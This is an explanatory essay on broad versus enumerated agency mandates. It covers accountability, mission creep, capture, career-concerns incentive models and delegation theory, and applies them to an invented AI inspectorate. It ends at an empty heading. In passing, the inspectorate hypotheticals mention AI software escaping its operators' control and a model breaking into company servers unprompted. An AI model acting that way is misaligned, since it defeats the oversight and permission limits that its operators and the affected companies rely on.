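# Broad and enumerated agency mandates: accountability, mission creep and capture, and what they mean for AI oversight bodies

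## What a mandate is, and how breadth differs from vagueness

An agency mandate is the set of purposes, tasks, limits and powers that a law or a minister gives to a public body. Food-safety regulators and central banks have mandates, as do the newer bodies that watch frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An enumerated mandate names the hazards or tasks the agency may deal with, such as testing drinking water for lead. A broad mandate covers many hazards, industries or tasks, and may be as short as a single phrase about protecting the public. Lawyers, economists and political scientists disagree about which serves the public better, and some think the choice matters less than who runs and funds the agency.

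### What a mandate contains and who writes it

A meat inspectorate's purpose might be to keep contaminated meat off the market. Its tasks might be to visit slaughterhouses and sample carcasses, and its powers to enter premises and seize stock. Its limit might be that another body is responsible for restaurants. A mandate may have only some of these parts, but an inspectorate with a grand purpose and no right of entry can do little. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's online guide, *Principles for the Governance of Regulators*, lists "requisite powers" right after a clearly defined purpose. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, also lists "capacities" among the things regulators have. An agency needs capacities such as staff, money and skill, but they are not part of its mandate.

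A mandate limits an agency even on subjects it doesn't mention. The legal scholar Mashaw (2005) observes in *Structuring a “Dense Complexity”* that, for public officials, the basic legal principle is that everything the law has not authorized is prohibited. An agency that wants to take up a new subject therefore has to find the authority somewhere in its mandate. A company, by contrast, may sell umbrellas this year and software the next, and its charter no longer specifies what it will make.

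Legislatures write most mandates, but seldom all at once. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on the design of regulatory agencies, traces an agency's present duties to its founding law, later laws, and its own reorganizations. For example, the U.S. Social Security Administration began by paying benefits. Congress later told it to judge disability claims as well, which required its employees to be far more adversarial towards applicants.

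Presidents and ministers also give agencies instructions. In the United States, these instructions carry weight in practice but don't change the law. Mashaw considers "The President told me to do it" practically authoritative but legally irrelevant. Where a minister set up the body without a statute, as with some AI institutes, the minister's successor can rewrite the mandate.

### Breadth and vagueness

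A mandate's breadth is how many hazards, industries or tasks it covers, and its vagueness is how much its wording leaves open about what the agency must do or when it has succeeded. For example, a law that told an agency to test for 400 named chemicals, each against a numerical limit, would be broad but hardly vague, while one that told it to keep a single chemical at "acceptable" levels would be narrow but very vague.

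Writers on the subject often treat breadth and vagueness as the same thing. The Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), for instance, describes instructions to regulate in the "public interest" or to set "just and reasonable" rates as broad directives of a kind that American courts have consistently upheld. "Just and reasonable" is vague, but a body that sets rates for one network of pipelines has a narrow job.

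Carrigan and Poole distinguish vagueness from breadth when they explain why an agency's purpose may be unclear. An agency has to guess what lawmakers intended when its law is open-ended, but when it has several goals, it may understand each one and still not know which comes first. Scholars call the second problem priority goal ambiguity. It is one of four dimensions of goal ambiguity, the extent to which an agency's goals can be interpreted in different ways.

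American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that Congress must make clear both "the general policy" an agency is to pursue and the "boundaries" of its authority. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that under the same ruling, the acceptable amount of discretion shrinks as an agency's power widens. Congress must give more guidance for a decision that affects the whole national economy than for defining a country grain elevator. This rule depends on scope and discretion being different properties.

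Free-speech law offers a looser parallel. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court considered whether a ban on disruptive noise beside schools was too vague and, separately, whether it was too broad. It upheld the ban on both counts. MTSU's *Grayned v. City of Rockford*, a university reference entry, reports that the Court also noted that even a precise law can be overbroad. Overbreadth there concerns protected speech rather than how many jobs an agency has, but a precisely worded mandate can also be broad.

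All four combinations exist among real agencies.

| | Precise wording | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | U.S. Federal Election Commission: money in federal elections, with contribution limits in dollars and fixed reporting dates | FCC: communications services for everyone "at reasonable charges" |
| **Broad** | U.S. Internal Revenue Service: taxes on households and firms in every industry, with rates, thresholds and deadlines in figures | U.S. Forest Service: wildlife, timber, grazing and mineral exploration, in the combination that best meets the people's needs |

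These classifications are rough. The FCC counts as narrow because it deals with one sector, and the phrase about charges, which the U.S. Supreme Court quotes from the Communications Act of 1934, covers only part of its duties. Parts of the tax code are vague too. Large agencies tend to fit more than one cell. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, for example, regulates air, water and solid waste, and Carrigan and Poole note that its strategic plan had separate goals for each target alongside goals for the whole agency.

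Breadth also depends on what one counts. Carrigan and Poole describe agencies that Congress or a ministry has organized around a problem, an industry or a task. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission addresses one problem, hazardous products, across many industries. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, as they describe it, oversees one industry, offshore oil and gas, while the Antitrust Division of the U.S. Department of Justice is organized around one task, litigation. An agency that is narrow by one of these measures may be broad by another. Even the number of goals depends partly on wording, since a regulator that must weigh the benefits and costs of its rules has two goals, or one if it calls the goal "efficient regulation".

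Breadth and vagueness call for different remedies. A legislature can make a mandate less vague by defining its terms, without reducing what the agency covers. Moving tasks to another agency makes the mandate narrower but doesn't clarify a word like "reasonable". Most of the problems that the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Mandate Clarity* warns of come from vagueness: firms unsure what the law requires, doubts about the regulator's authority, and delay and expense while an ambiguous phrase is authoritatively interpreted. Shortening the list of duties would not solve these problems if the remaining duties were still vague.

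### Accountability, and how agencies go astray

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an official or agency must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the agency may face consequences. This is narrower than the way politicians use the word, which covers almost anything good about government. The definition raises three questions about an agency, namely to whom it answers, for what, and with what consequence. Mashaw prefers six questions, adding who must answer, through what process and by what standards. The standards matter most for a study of mandates because the wording of a mandate supplies many of them, though "for what" can be taken to include them.

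The answers vary with the forum. A court asks whether the agency obeyed the law, and can annul its actions. A minister asks whether the agency followed official policy, and may be able to dismiss its head. A legislative committee asks whether the agency's choices were politically acceptable, and the penalty may be no worse than hostile questioning. Mashaw calls the complaint about "unaccountable bureaucrats" always false, because officials always answer to somebody, and critics who make it usually want a different forum or a different standard.

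Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. An agency that publishes its findings is transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific forum can question it and it may face consequences. Control is broader than accountability and includes orders and laws that direct conduct in advance, such as a mandate. Accountability mostly comes afterwards, when a forum compares the agency's conduct with its mandate.

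Mission creep is the gradual spread of an agency's work beyond the purposes the law authorized. Taking on a new task assigned by statute is not mission creep. To prove mission creep, critics must show that an agency has crossed a boundary, which is easier when the agency has a list of tasks than when it has a general duty. So it is uncertain whether a broad mandate prevents mission creep or only makes it hard to see.

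Bureaucratic drift is the gap between what an agency does and what the legislature that enacted its mandate wanted. An agency can drift without expanding, for instance by neglecting a task or carrying it out in a way the legislature would have disliked. Showing drift requires knowing what the legislature wanted, and a vague law is poor evidence of that.

Regulatory capture is the steady shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, caused by the industry's own influence. This definition follows *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which treats that influence as essential. A rule that benefits an industry does not necessarily result from capture, because drift, coincidence or a mistake could produce the same benefit. The book also treats capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture the public still gains something from regulation,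 while under strong capture it would be better off if the legislature abolished or replaced the regulation.

### Three mandates for an AI inspectorate

An invented case makes these differences easier to follow. Suppose a legislature sets up an AI inspectorate, gives it staff, a budget and the legal right to obtain new models from their developers, and then hesitates between three wordings:

- **Mandate A:** "reduce serious risks from advanced AI".
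- **Mandate B:** "test new models for cyber, biological and chemical misuse and report the results each year".
- **Mandate C:** mandate B, plus a set procedure for adding hazards.

Mandate A is broad. It lets the inspectorate look into almost anything, including a model that helps a novice make a nerve agent, chatbots that draw teenagers towards self-harm, and software that escapes its operators' control. The law doesn't need amending when a new danger appears. The mandate is also vague, because it doesn't define "serious", "advanced" or "reduce". It states a purpose but names no task. On Mashaw's principle, a purpose doesn't authorize everything that would serve it, so the inspectorate could study a dangerous model and still find that a court would not let it block the model's release. The inspectorate can refuse nearly any particular request by answering that other risks are more serious,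 but it cannot easily say that the subject is outside its mandate.

Mandate B is nearly the reverse. The inspectorate must test for all three kinds of misuse and report every year, and it may not skip biology even if a minister is more interested in hacking. If asked to examine chatbots and self-harm, it must decline because it lacks the authority. If it finds a dangerous model in testing, it reports the finding but has no mandate to do anything further.

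Mandate B is narrow and far more precise than mandate A, but it still leaves open how thorough a test must be and whether a modest update makes a model "new". Lawyers could also argue over whether it was "misuse" if a model broke into a company's servers without anyone telling it to.

Mandate C begins with the same three hazards. The inspectorate must decline the self-harm request today, but someone can propose self-harm as a fourth hazard, and if the proposal is approved, the inspectorate must test for it. Much depends on who may propose a hazard, who approves it, how long that takes, and whether hazards can also be removed. A catch-all clause at the end of the list, such as "and any other serious risk", would instead let the inspectorate decide for itself to take up unlisted matters. Adding that clause to mandate B would produce something close to mandate A. Mandate C could also become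 broad over time, with twenty hazards on the list, and still be fairly precise.

None of the three wordings specifies who the inspectorate answers to. In Bovens's terms, the yearly report in mandates B and C is only transparency until a committee or minister has the right to question the inspectors about it and to act if the answers are bad.

People who favor lists, people who favor broad duties, and people who think the wording matters little disagree on four points. The first is whether anyone can measure the agency's performance. An outsider can check that the tests in mandate B took place, but completing them doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. The second is whether legislatures and courts can hold the agency to its mandate, since even a clear mandate has to be enforced. The third is whether the agency strays from its mandate, and whether a list prevents that or keeps it from adapting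 as the hazards change. The fourth is whether industry captures the agency. A developer might find it easier to get a loosely worded duty interpreted in its favor, or easier to dominate a small agency that deals with nobody else.

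## The case for a short list of tasks

People who favor enumerated mandates want the legislature to pick a few tasks, write them into the law and leave the rest to somebody else. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that staff work better when they agree on what the job is. Theodore Lowi, also a political scientist, and the former central banker Paul Tucker cared more about who chooses an agency's goals. The economists Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole built a model in which each added task weakens an official's incentive to work hard.

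### Critical tasks and a sense of mission

Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) starts with what an agency's front-line staff do each day. Wilson describes an agency's critical tasks as the ones these staff must get right for the agency to cope with its main problem. If most of the staff understand those tasks in the same way and believe in them, the agency has what he calls a sense of mission. A mission in this sense is what the staff think they are there to do, as distinct from the mandate, which legislators write.

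A shared mission helps an agency recruit, and it makes the agency easier to run because managers don't have to watch people who already want to do the job. Tirole's *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2023) summarizes Wilson's advice as avoiding vague objectives, settling on a set of critical tasks, and hiring specialists to carry them out. One of Wilson's examples of success is the U.S. Social Security Administration in its original job of paying benefits accurately and on time.

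Wilson also thought agencies should mostly refuse tasks that differ from their core work, especially tasks that compete with it. Many do refuse, and J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of narcotics enforcement for decades. Economists such as William Niskanen and Gordon Tullock had assumed that bureaucrats try to expand their agencies, so these refusals need explaining. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, conjectures that officials avoid new work when they don't know whether they would be good at it. He allows that fear of more oversight, or a clash of cultures, might explain the refusals better.

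Wilson admitted that a strong mission leads staff to neglect work that falls outside it. Diplomats take little interest in the security of their embassies, narcotics agents play down improper prescriptions written by doctors, and admirals who rose by commanding aircraft carriers don't press for more minesweepers. All of this work was part of the agency's job, so putting a task on a legal list doesn't make it part of the mission. A supporter of short lists can answer that somebody else should have the neglected task, but that may only move the problem. Carrigan, in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, finds that agencies managing conflicting relationships are less likely to reach their goals, but that separating or ranking the missions can lead to neglect and poor coordination.

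### Who chooses the goals

In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), Lowi objected to laws that gave an agency power without standards for using it. Congress would declare that some part of the economy ought to be fair or safe, and leave the agency to work out what that meant. In Lowi's view, the agency then made its policy by bargaining with whichever groups were organized enough to take part. He called this system interest-group liberalism. He thought it corrupted democratic government even when a particular bargain was sensible, because there was no independent rule for judging the result.

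Lowi objected to the vagueness of laws more than to their breadth. He wanted the courts to strike down vague laws, as the Supreme Court had done in 1935 to a statute that let the president approve industry "codes of fair competition". He also wanted agencies to issue general rules early instead of deciding case by case. He proposed that every law founding an agency should lapse after five to ten years unless Congress renewed it.

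In *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, discusses agencies that politicians cannot direct from day to day, such as independent central banks. Voters cannot remove the people who run these agencies, so he wants elected legislators to set an objective clear enough for outsiders to monitor whether the agency is meeting it. An inflation target of 2% meets this standard, but an instruction to promote prosperity would not, because the agency's leaders would have to decide what counts as prosperity and who should get more of it. Tucker thinks unelected officials should not make large choices about distribution or values.

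He would let a legislature give one agency several missions if they are intrinsically connected and if combining them would work materially better than having separate agencies. Each mission should then have its own monitorable objective and its own decision-making committee. His argument therefore supports a short list of objectives rather than a short list of tasks. A central bank with an inflation target, for example, has one clear objective and considerable freedom over how to reach it.

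Alesina and Tabellini (2008), in *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, use economic theory to divide tasks in a similar way. They would give unelected officials the tasks where politicians tend to think too short-term or where vested interests have large stakes. They would leave politicians the tasks where it is unclear what society wants or where the losers have to be compensated. On this reasoning, a legislature should settle contested social goals itself, however capable the agency is.

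### How added tasks weaken the reward for effort

Few agencies pay their officials by results. Tirole's explanation is that most agencies have several goals, some of which can't be measured, and nobody has settled how much each one counts. Paying for the measurable part can also damage the rest, as when a tax collector raises more money by harassing taxpayers. Many agencies are also the only one of their kind, so they have no rival to be compared with. Officials still have a reason to appear competent because they care about promotion, re-election and jobs in the private sector, a motive economists call career concerns.

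Bengt Holmström devised the basic model in 1982, and Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, generalized it. In its simplest form an official does one task today and looks for a better job tomorrow. The result of today's work is a sum:

result = talent + effort + luck

Nobody, including the official, knows the official's talent for certain, and only the official knows how much effort they put in. Everyone can see the result, but no contract ties pay to it, so the official's current salary is fixed. Later, employers will compete for the official and offer a salary equal to their best estimate of that talent.

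To form the estimate, employers first subtract the effort they expect from an ambitious person. What remains is talent mixed with luck. If officials differ a lot in talent and luck plays a small part, a good result mostly indicates talent. Write V for the variance of talent, meaning how widely it is spread among officials, and N for the variance of luck, or noise. When both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, employers credit talent with this share of any surprise in the result:

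V / (V + N)

If the variances are equal, the share is 1/2. Suppose average talent is 10 and employers expect an effort of 2, so they expect a result of 12. If the result is 14, they attribute half of the surprise to talent and raise their estimate of talent from 10 to 11.

The official can also work out that one more unit of effort raises the result by one and employers' estimate of talent by 1/2. If we assume people value future pay as much as present pay, the marginal reward for effort is 1/2, and the official works until the burden of another unit would exceed that reward. Employers allow for this effort, so it doesn't mislead them. The official still can't relax, because employers would mistake a lazy year for a lack of talent.

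Now add tasks. Suppose the same talent matters for all of them, each has its own independent luck, and employers see every result. Employers will average the surprises, since some of the luck cancels out, and they trust the average more than they would a single result. With two tasks and equal variances they credit 2/3 of the average surprise to talent, and with four tasks 4/5. But an extra hour of work goes into only one task, and so moves only a half or a quarter of the average. The marginal reward for effort on any one of k tasks is:

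V / (kV + N)

This gives 1/2 for one task, 1/3 for two and 1/5 for four. In the earlier example, an official who beats expectations by 2 on one of two tasks and just meets them on the other now gains 2/3 of a point in estimated talent instead of a full point. The one-task value matches the formula Dewatripont and colleagues derive, and the other two follow from the same rule for estimating talent. In their companion paper, *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999), they apply a multitask model to government agencies and conclude that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives. Tirole later summarized the finding as "grasp all, lose all", meaning that a longer list of tasks typically reduces both the agency's total effort and its effort on each task.

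Whether total effort falls depends on the official's cost of effort. In the table, this cost is half the square of the effort. In the third column, the tasks compete for the same working day, so the cost depends on total effort. In the last column, each task has a separate cost, so hard work on one doesn't make work on another more tiring.

| Number of tasks | Marginal reward for effort | Total effort, shared cost | Total effort, separate costs |
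|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

Adding tasks reduces effort on each one whether or not work on one task makes the others harder, but it reduces total effort only when it does. For an official with a full diary, that is the more realistic assumption.

The result also weakens if the tasks draw on unrelated talents. Suppose an official tests AI models for help with hacking and for help with making pathogens, and skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other. Employers then have no reason to average the two results. If the next job needs both skills and pays for each in full, the marginal reward stays at 1/2 for each task, however many tasks there are. If the next job needs only one of the skills, the official has no career reason to work on the other. And if employers give each skill half the weight they would give a single one, the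 reward for each task is 1/4, which is lower than with a common talent. So the model supports a short list most clearly when the tasks test the same general ability and the official has to divide the same hours among them.

The model describes one official's job, and an agency with twenty tasks can still give each official just one. *The economics of career concerns, part II* concludes that this kind of specialization strengthens officials' incentives. In such an agency, a long list of tasks would mainly reduce the effort of the head and others whose reputations depend on the agency's whole record. The model also leaves out bonuses and other explicit rewards, as *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) points out. That omission matters less for government than for companies.

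Better measurement isn't a sure remedy. *Career Concerns and Asymmetric Missions* (Nikolova 2004) shows, in an additive model with two tasks, that more precise information can distort how an official divides effort between them and leave the employer worse off. In the one-task model, by contrast, effort rises as luck matters less.

Some tasks also go together better than others. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) reviews the economic advice, which is to group tasks that employers can measure about equally well and to keep conflicting tasks in separate jobs. Tirole gives the example of an electricity company that must sell more power and advise its customers on using less. Even a short list is badly chosen if it combines tasks like these.

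### Fuzzy missions

In the additive model, talent shows in the result even if the official makes no effort, which is unrealistic for many jobs. Tirole therefore considers a version in which the result is talent multiplied by effort, so that employers learn nothing about an official's talent from a task the official ignores. Two self-fulfilling outcomes are then possible. If employers expect no effort on a task, they ignore the results, and the official has no reason to work on it. If they expect serious effort, they can judge talent from the results, and the official has good reason to make that effort.

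Tirole gives the example of a lawyer at the U.S. Department of Justice who could try to win as many cases as possible or choose cases that make economic sense. If future employers count victories, they will learn little about the lawyer's ability from the economics of the cases, because they know the lawyer wasn't trying to get the economics right. It is then rational for the lawyer to neglect the economics.

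The wording of a mandate can therefore matter even when it changes nobody's pay or powers. When the law is clear, officials and outsiders know which results to look at, which can move them towards the outcome in which officials make an effort. A strong leader can do the same without a clear law. Gifford Pinchot, who ran the U.S. government's forestry service from 1898, gave his staff the mission of managing forests when the agency's overall mission was vague.

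A legislature that assigns two tasks may get only one done. Suppose a weak official would fail at both tasks however hard he tried, while a strong one can succeed at either. A single success then proves his ability and a second adds nothing to that proof, so the strong official puts all his effort into one task. Officials will divide their effort if employers need to see success at both, but in one of Tirole's examples, a slight personal preference for one task is enough to upset this balance.

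A mission is fuzzy when an official concentrates on one goal and outsiders don't know which. Tirole compares this to a student who works at either Latin or mathematics. If the student passes Latin and fails mathematics, an examiner will suspect that the student concentrated on Latin, but can't rule out a lack of ability in mathematics. Outsiders therefore give less than full credit for a good result and less than full blame for a bad one. In the examples that Tirole and Dewatripont worked out, officials have less reason to work than they would with a single known goal.

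The invented AI inspectorate would be vulnerable to this under mandate A, the general duty to reduce serious risks. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital network, its director could say the inspectorate had spent the year on biological weapons. After a biological attack, the director could say it had spent the year on hacking. Either explanation might be true, but a parliamentary committee would have trouble checking. A published list of priorities for the year would remove much of the excuse, and the director could issue one without a change in the law.

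*The economics of career concerns, part II* argues that fuzzy missions are worse for incentives than multiple missions that outsiders can identify. It also predicts that agencies with several missions will receive less autonomy. On this account, legislators supervise such agencies closely partly because the agencies' mandates prevent them from relying on officials' career motives.

### Tirole on agencies with social goals

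Tirole, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2014, returned to the subject in the 2023 essay because people were asking central banks to fight climate change and competition authorities to pursue social justice. He thinks these goals are worthy but doubts that these are the right agencies to pursue them.

Tirole accepts that a central bank should include climate risk in its stress tests, which check whether banks could survive a bad shock, because its mandate already covers financial stability. He objects to looser safety rules for banks that make climate-friendly loans, since these risk another crisis like the one that began with subprime mortgages. The central bank has no democratic authority for such a policy, and it lacks the staff to check companies' claims about their emissions. If it acts anyway, voters can no longer tell who is in charge of environmental policy. Tirole also finds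 it odd that a political system should refuse to put a price on carbon and then ask its central bank to step in.

The established goal of competition authorities is to protect consumers, usually by preventing companies from fixing prices. A movement named after the American judge Louis Brandeis wants the authorities to also consider wages, inequality, the environment and the political power of large companies. Tirole fears that companies would exploit these wider goals by presenting a cartel as a green agreement. He doesn't rule out all green agreements, but an authority that allows one needs a clear way to weigh the harm to consumers against the environmental benefit.

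The Dutch authority tried that weighing when electricity producers proposed to close coal-fired plants together. The closures would have cost Dutch consumers about €75 million a year. The authority valued the avoided emissions at €30 million at most, and since the European limit on total emissions would not have changed, it expected no real environmental gain. It ruled against the agreement. The calculation was possible only because the authority had a price for emissions, and many social goals have no such price.

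Tirole also discusses the European Commission's 2021 case against German carmakers, which had colluded over the equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. Research he cites found that the collusion harmed society but benefited car buyers, partly because smaller tanks for the cleaning fluid left more room in the trunk. An authority meant to protect consumers had therefore punished conduct that benefited them. Tirole approves of the outcome but not the process, because he thinks environment ministries should have enforced the emission standards.

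His warnings go beyond these two fields. An agency that gets new missions without new resources has to take staff from its old ones, which he calls mission substitution. This is especially likely when the new missions matter to politicians who influence the careers of the agency's leaders. Governments may use the agency's wider role as an excuse not to act themselves. An independent agency that takes up political questions also gives politicians a reason to take away its independence, which legislatures grant on the understanding that the agency's powers are limited and its goals are set from outside.

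He also worries about too many agencies working in one field. If central banks, competition authorities and courts all pursue climate goals, companies have to guess how each will judge them, and perhaps nobody is really accountable. Enumeration alone would not solve this, because several agencies could have climate policy on their lists.

The essay supports these warnings with theory and examples, not statistics. Tirole points out that independent central banks have controlled inflation better than the politically controlled banks before them. But central banks tended to gain independence and a narrower focus at the same time, so we cannot tell from their record how much of the improvement came from the focus.

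Tirole concedes that critics of narrow missions have a valid point about unforeseen circumstances. He thinks a central bank is justified in going beyond its usual role when a banking or government-debt crisis coincides with political deadlock, and he approves of the direction central banks took in the financial crisis, the euro crisis and the pandemic. He even calls it a respectable view that a central bank might fight climate change as a very last resort. But he does not count climate change or inequality as unforeseen, since governments have long known about both and could legislate. Tucker would have legislators decide beforehand what should happen when an agency reaches the limit of its mandate in a crisis.

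## The case for a broad mandate, and the case that wording matters little

Tirole and Tucker would let an agency go beyond its usual tasks in an unforeseen emergency. Supporters of broad mandates think surprises are too common to treat as exceptions. They also argue that lists of tasks leave gaps between agencies and draw officials towards work that is easy to count. Other scholars think both sides pay too much attention to a mandate's wording, because an agency's money, leaders and internal organization have more effect on what it does.

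### Hazards that nobody listed

A legislature can list only the hazards it knows about. The U.S. Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabeled medicines, the abuses that reformers had campaigned against, but it didn't require manufacturers to show that a medicine was safe. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a new antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and more than 100 people died. Federal inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring safety tests.

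Congress fixed the law only after the deaths, though people who favor lists can answer that it acted quickly. Officials with a general duty to keep dangerous medicines off the market, and the power to seize them, would not have needed a lucky mistake on the label. A procedure for adding hazards, like the one in mandate C for the invented AI inspectorate, helps only if somebody notices the hazard early enough to propose it. A broad duty doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice, but it lets officials look for hazards without asking permission first.

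### Why legislators delegate

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compare a legislature's choice to a company's decision whether to make a part or buy it. Legislators can write detailed policy themselves, which takes time and expertise, or leave it to officials who know more but may want something different. A stripped-down version of the theory starts from a sum:

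outcome = policy + surprise

The surprise might be how dangerous a new technology turns out to be. Legislators have to set policy before they find out, while officials can wait. Write S for the variance of the surprise, and d for the distance between the outcome legislators want and the one officials want. If the cost of missing the target rises with the square of the miss, legislators who write the policy themselves lose S on average. If they delegate, officials correct for the surprise but aim at their own target, and legislators lose d². They do better to delegate when:

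d² < S

Suppose officials would miss the legislators' target by 2 units, which gives the legislators a loss of 4. In a familiar field, where S is 1, legislators should write the policy themselves. In a new field, where S is 9, they should delegate, even though they know the officials disagree with them. They can also compromise by giving officials discretion within fixed limits.

Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory against more than 250 major U.S. laws from the decades after the Second World War. Congress gave agencies more discretion in technically complicated fields, and less when one party controlled Congress and the other held the presidency. Both results fit the theory. Divided government, for instance, usually means a larger gap between the policies Congress prefers and those the agency prefers.

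Legislators' choices don't necessarily serve the public, however. Other political scientists, such as Morris Fiorina, suspect that legislators often delegate to avoid blame for hard decisions. The theory is also more about vagueness than breadth. If Congress doesn't know what to do about a single hazard, it has just as much reason to give an agency great discretion over that hazard alone. The theory supports a broad mandate only where legislators are also unsure which hazards will matter.

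### Counted and uncounted work

Bengt Holmström, who devised the career-concerns model, made a different argument with the economist Paul Milgrom in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They showed why paying for the measurable part of a job can damage the rest, as in Tirole's example of the tax collector.

Suppose a food inspector visits kitchens, which a manager can count, and traces the causes of outbreaks, which the manager can't easily measure. The inspector would do a reasonable amount of both for a flat salary, out of pride or interest in the work. A bonus for kitchen visits produces more visits, but it also leaves the inspector with less energy for tracing. Let c be the amount of tracing effort lost for each extra unit of effort on visits. In a simple version of the model, where the two tasks are equally tiring and luck plays no part in the results, the best bonus for each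 unit of effort on visits is:

value of visits − c × value of tracing

If a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the public, and c is 1/2, the best bonus is 1/2. It would be 1 for an inspector who only visited kitchens. If a unit of tracing is worth 2 instead, the best bonus is zero, and if it is worth more, the manager should discourage extra visits. Luck in the measured results also reduces the best bonus, because most employees dislike an uncertain income and want compensation for it.

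Career concerns can distort officials' effort in the same way, even without bonuses. Supporters of broad mandates therefore expect officials with a list to put more effort into the items that are easiest to count and less into everything else. Under mandate B, the AI inspectorate's staff would complete their three kinds of test every year, but would have little reason to spend a month on a strange result that fitted none of the three.

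This is an argument against strong rewards for countable work. A legislature can list an agency's tasks without attaching such rewards, and a minister can do the same damage to an agency with a broad mandate by judging it on how many inspections it does. The advice to group equally measurable tasks, which goes back to Holmström and Milgrom, also favors specialization more than breadth.

### Gaps and turf fights

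Economists in this tradition also think that when doing one task makes another easier, the same person or organization should do both. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a dissertation on regulators with several missions, adds that one task may make another easier even when their goals conflict. For example, a government leases the seabed to get more oil and regulates drilling to reduce accidents, and these goals can conflict. But the same environmental study may help officials decide which areas to lease and what precautions to require there. Two separate agencies would have to share the study, pay for it twice or leave one of them without it.

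Congress faced a similar choice over the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, after the 2008 financial crisis. As Carrigan recounts in the book version of *Structured to Fail?*, defenders of the Federal Reserve's role in supervising banks said that direct contact with banks gave it useful data for monetary policy and helped it decide when to lend to a bank in trouble. Critics pointed out that its officials had been on site at the investment bank Lehman Brothers without stopping the accounting tricks that hid Lehman's debts. They also feared that the Federal Reserve might use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so conceal its own mistakes as a supervisor. Congress left bank supervision where it was, but created a vice chairman post to give the work more weight.

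Several bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission once shared responsibility for protecting borrowers. Reformers concluded that all of them had neglected it in favor of their core work, and Congress moved the task to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Supporters of broad mandates and supporters of narrow ones can both cite this case. A task shared among several agencies had gone undone, as supporters of broad mandates would predict, but the remedy was an agency with one job.

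Putting related tasks in one agency can prevent turf fights and duplicated work. Supporters of broad mandates add that an agency covering many industries is harder for any one of them to capture. But a broad mandate doesn't ensure that teams within the agency will cooperate. Carrigan and Poole warn that an agency can lose the benefits of coordination if it keeps its teams apart.

### Money, leaders and offices

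Even Wilson, who sides with those who favor short lists, doubted that the law was decisive. He thought organizational systems explained more of the difference between successful and unsuccessful agencies than legal arrangements or finances did, so he is only a partial ally of those who think money matters most.

A good example in Carrigan and Poole's review is the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work. In 1981 President Reagan chose Michael Connolly, who sympathized with business, as its general counsel. The commission's mandate stayed the same, but it began to bring fewer lawsuits almost immediately, and the number rose just as abruptly when Connolly left.

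The type of leader may also matter. Researchers found that agencies run by political appointees scored lower in program ratings from George W. Bush's administration than those run by career officials, apparently because many appointees lacked relevant experience. But appointees have better political connections, and elected officials can steer an agency through them, so a legislature that prefers career officials gives up some control.

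An agency can also keep its full mandate but lose the means to carry it out. Some scholars say this happened to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices U.S. financial markets and depends on Congress for its budget. Funding an agency through fees on the companies it regulates would protect it from this, but critics fear that the fees make it dependent on those companies. Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence for this fear.

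Managers can undo part of a legislature's design without changing the law. If they put two teams in different cities, hire people with different training for each and give them computer systems that don't connect, one agency can behave like two. Managers who do the reverse can help separate missions support each other. Carrigan and Poole conclude that structure matters but "management still matters".

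This evidence suggests that agencies can behave very differently under the same text, but it doesn't show that the text has no effect. A general counsel can bring fewer discrimination cases under almost any wording, but couldn't have made the commission inspect food. Leaders and budgets also change far more often than founding laws, so they may explain most of the change in one agency from year to year, even if mandates explain much of the difference between agencies.

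### Agencies that their opponents helped to design

Terry Moe, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that legislators often don't design agencies to work well. The groups that win a new agency know their opponents may hold power later, so they write detailed rules that bind the agency's future leaders, even though these rules make it slower and less flexible. The opponents usually can't block the law, but its sponsors need some of their votes, so the opponents get a say in the design and use it to secure extra reviews, divided authority and other obstacles that will weaken the agency.

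The 1970 U.S. law on workplace safety is an example of such a bargain. It gave rule-making and inspections to the Labor Department, research to an institute in another department, and appeals to an independent commission. Business groups, which considered the Labor Department too close to the unions, had wanted it to have less power. Moe also studied the Consumer Product Safety Commission. By Carrigan's account of that work, Congress, presidents and interest groups competed to direct the commission and hindered it by repeatedly changing its structure, procedures and mission.

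If Moe is right, a list may be short because the agency's enemies wanted it to be weak, or long and detailed because its friends feared the next president. Neither list would be good evidence of what a well-meaning legislature ought to write. But both sides would have had little reason to fight over the design if it made no difference. Moe's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that legislatures choose mandates well than to doubt that mandates have any effect.

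### The Minerals Management Service

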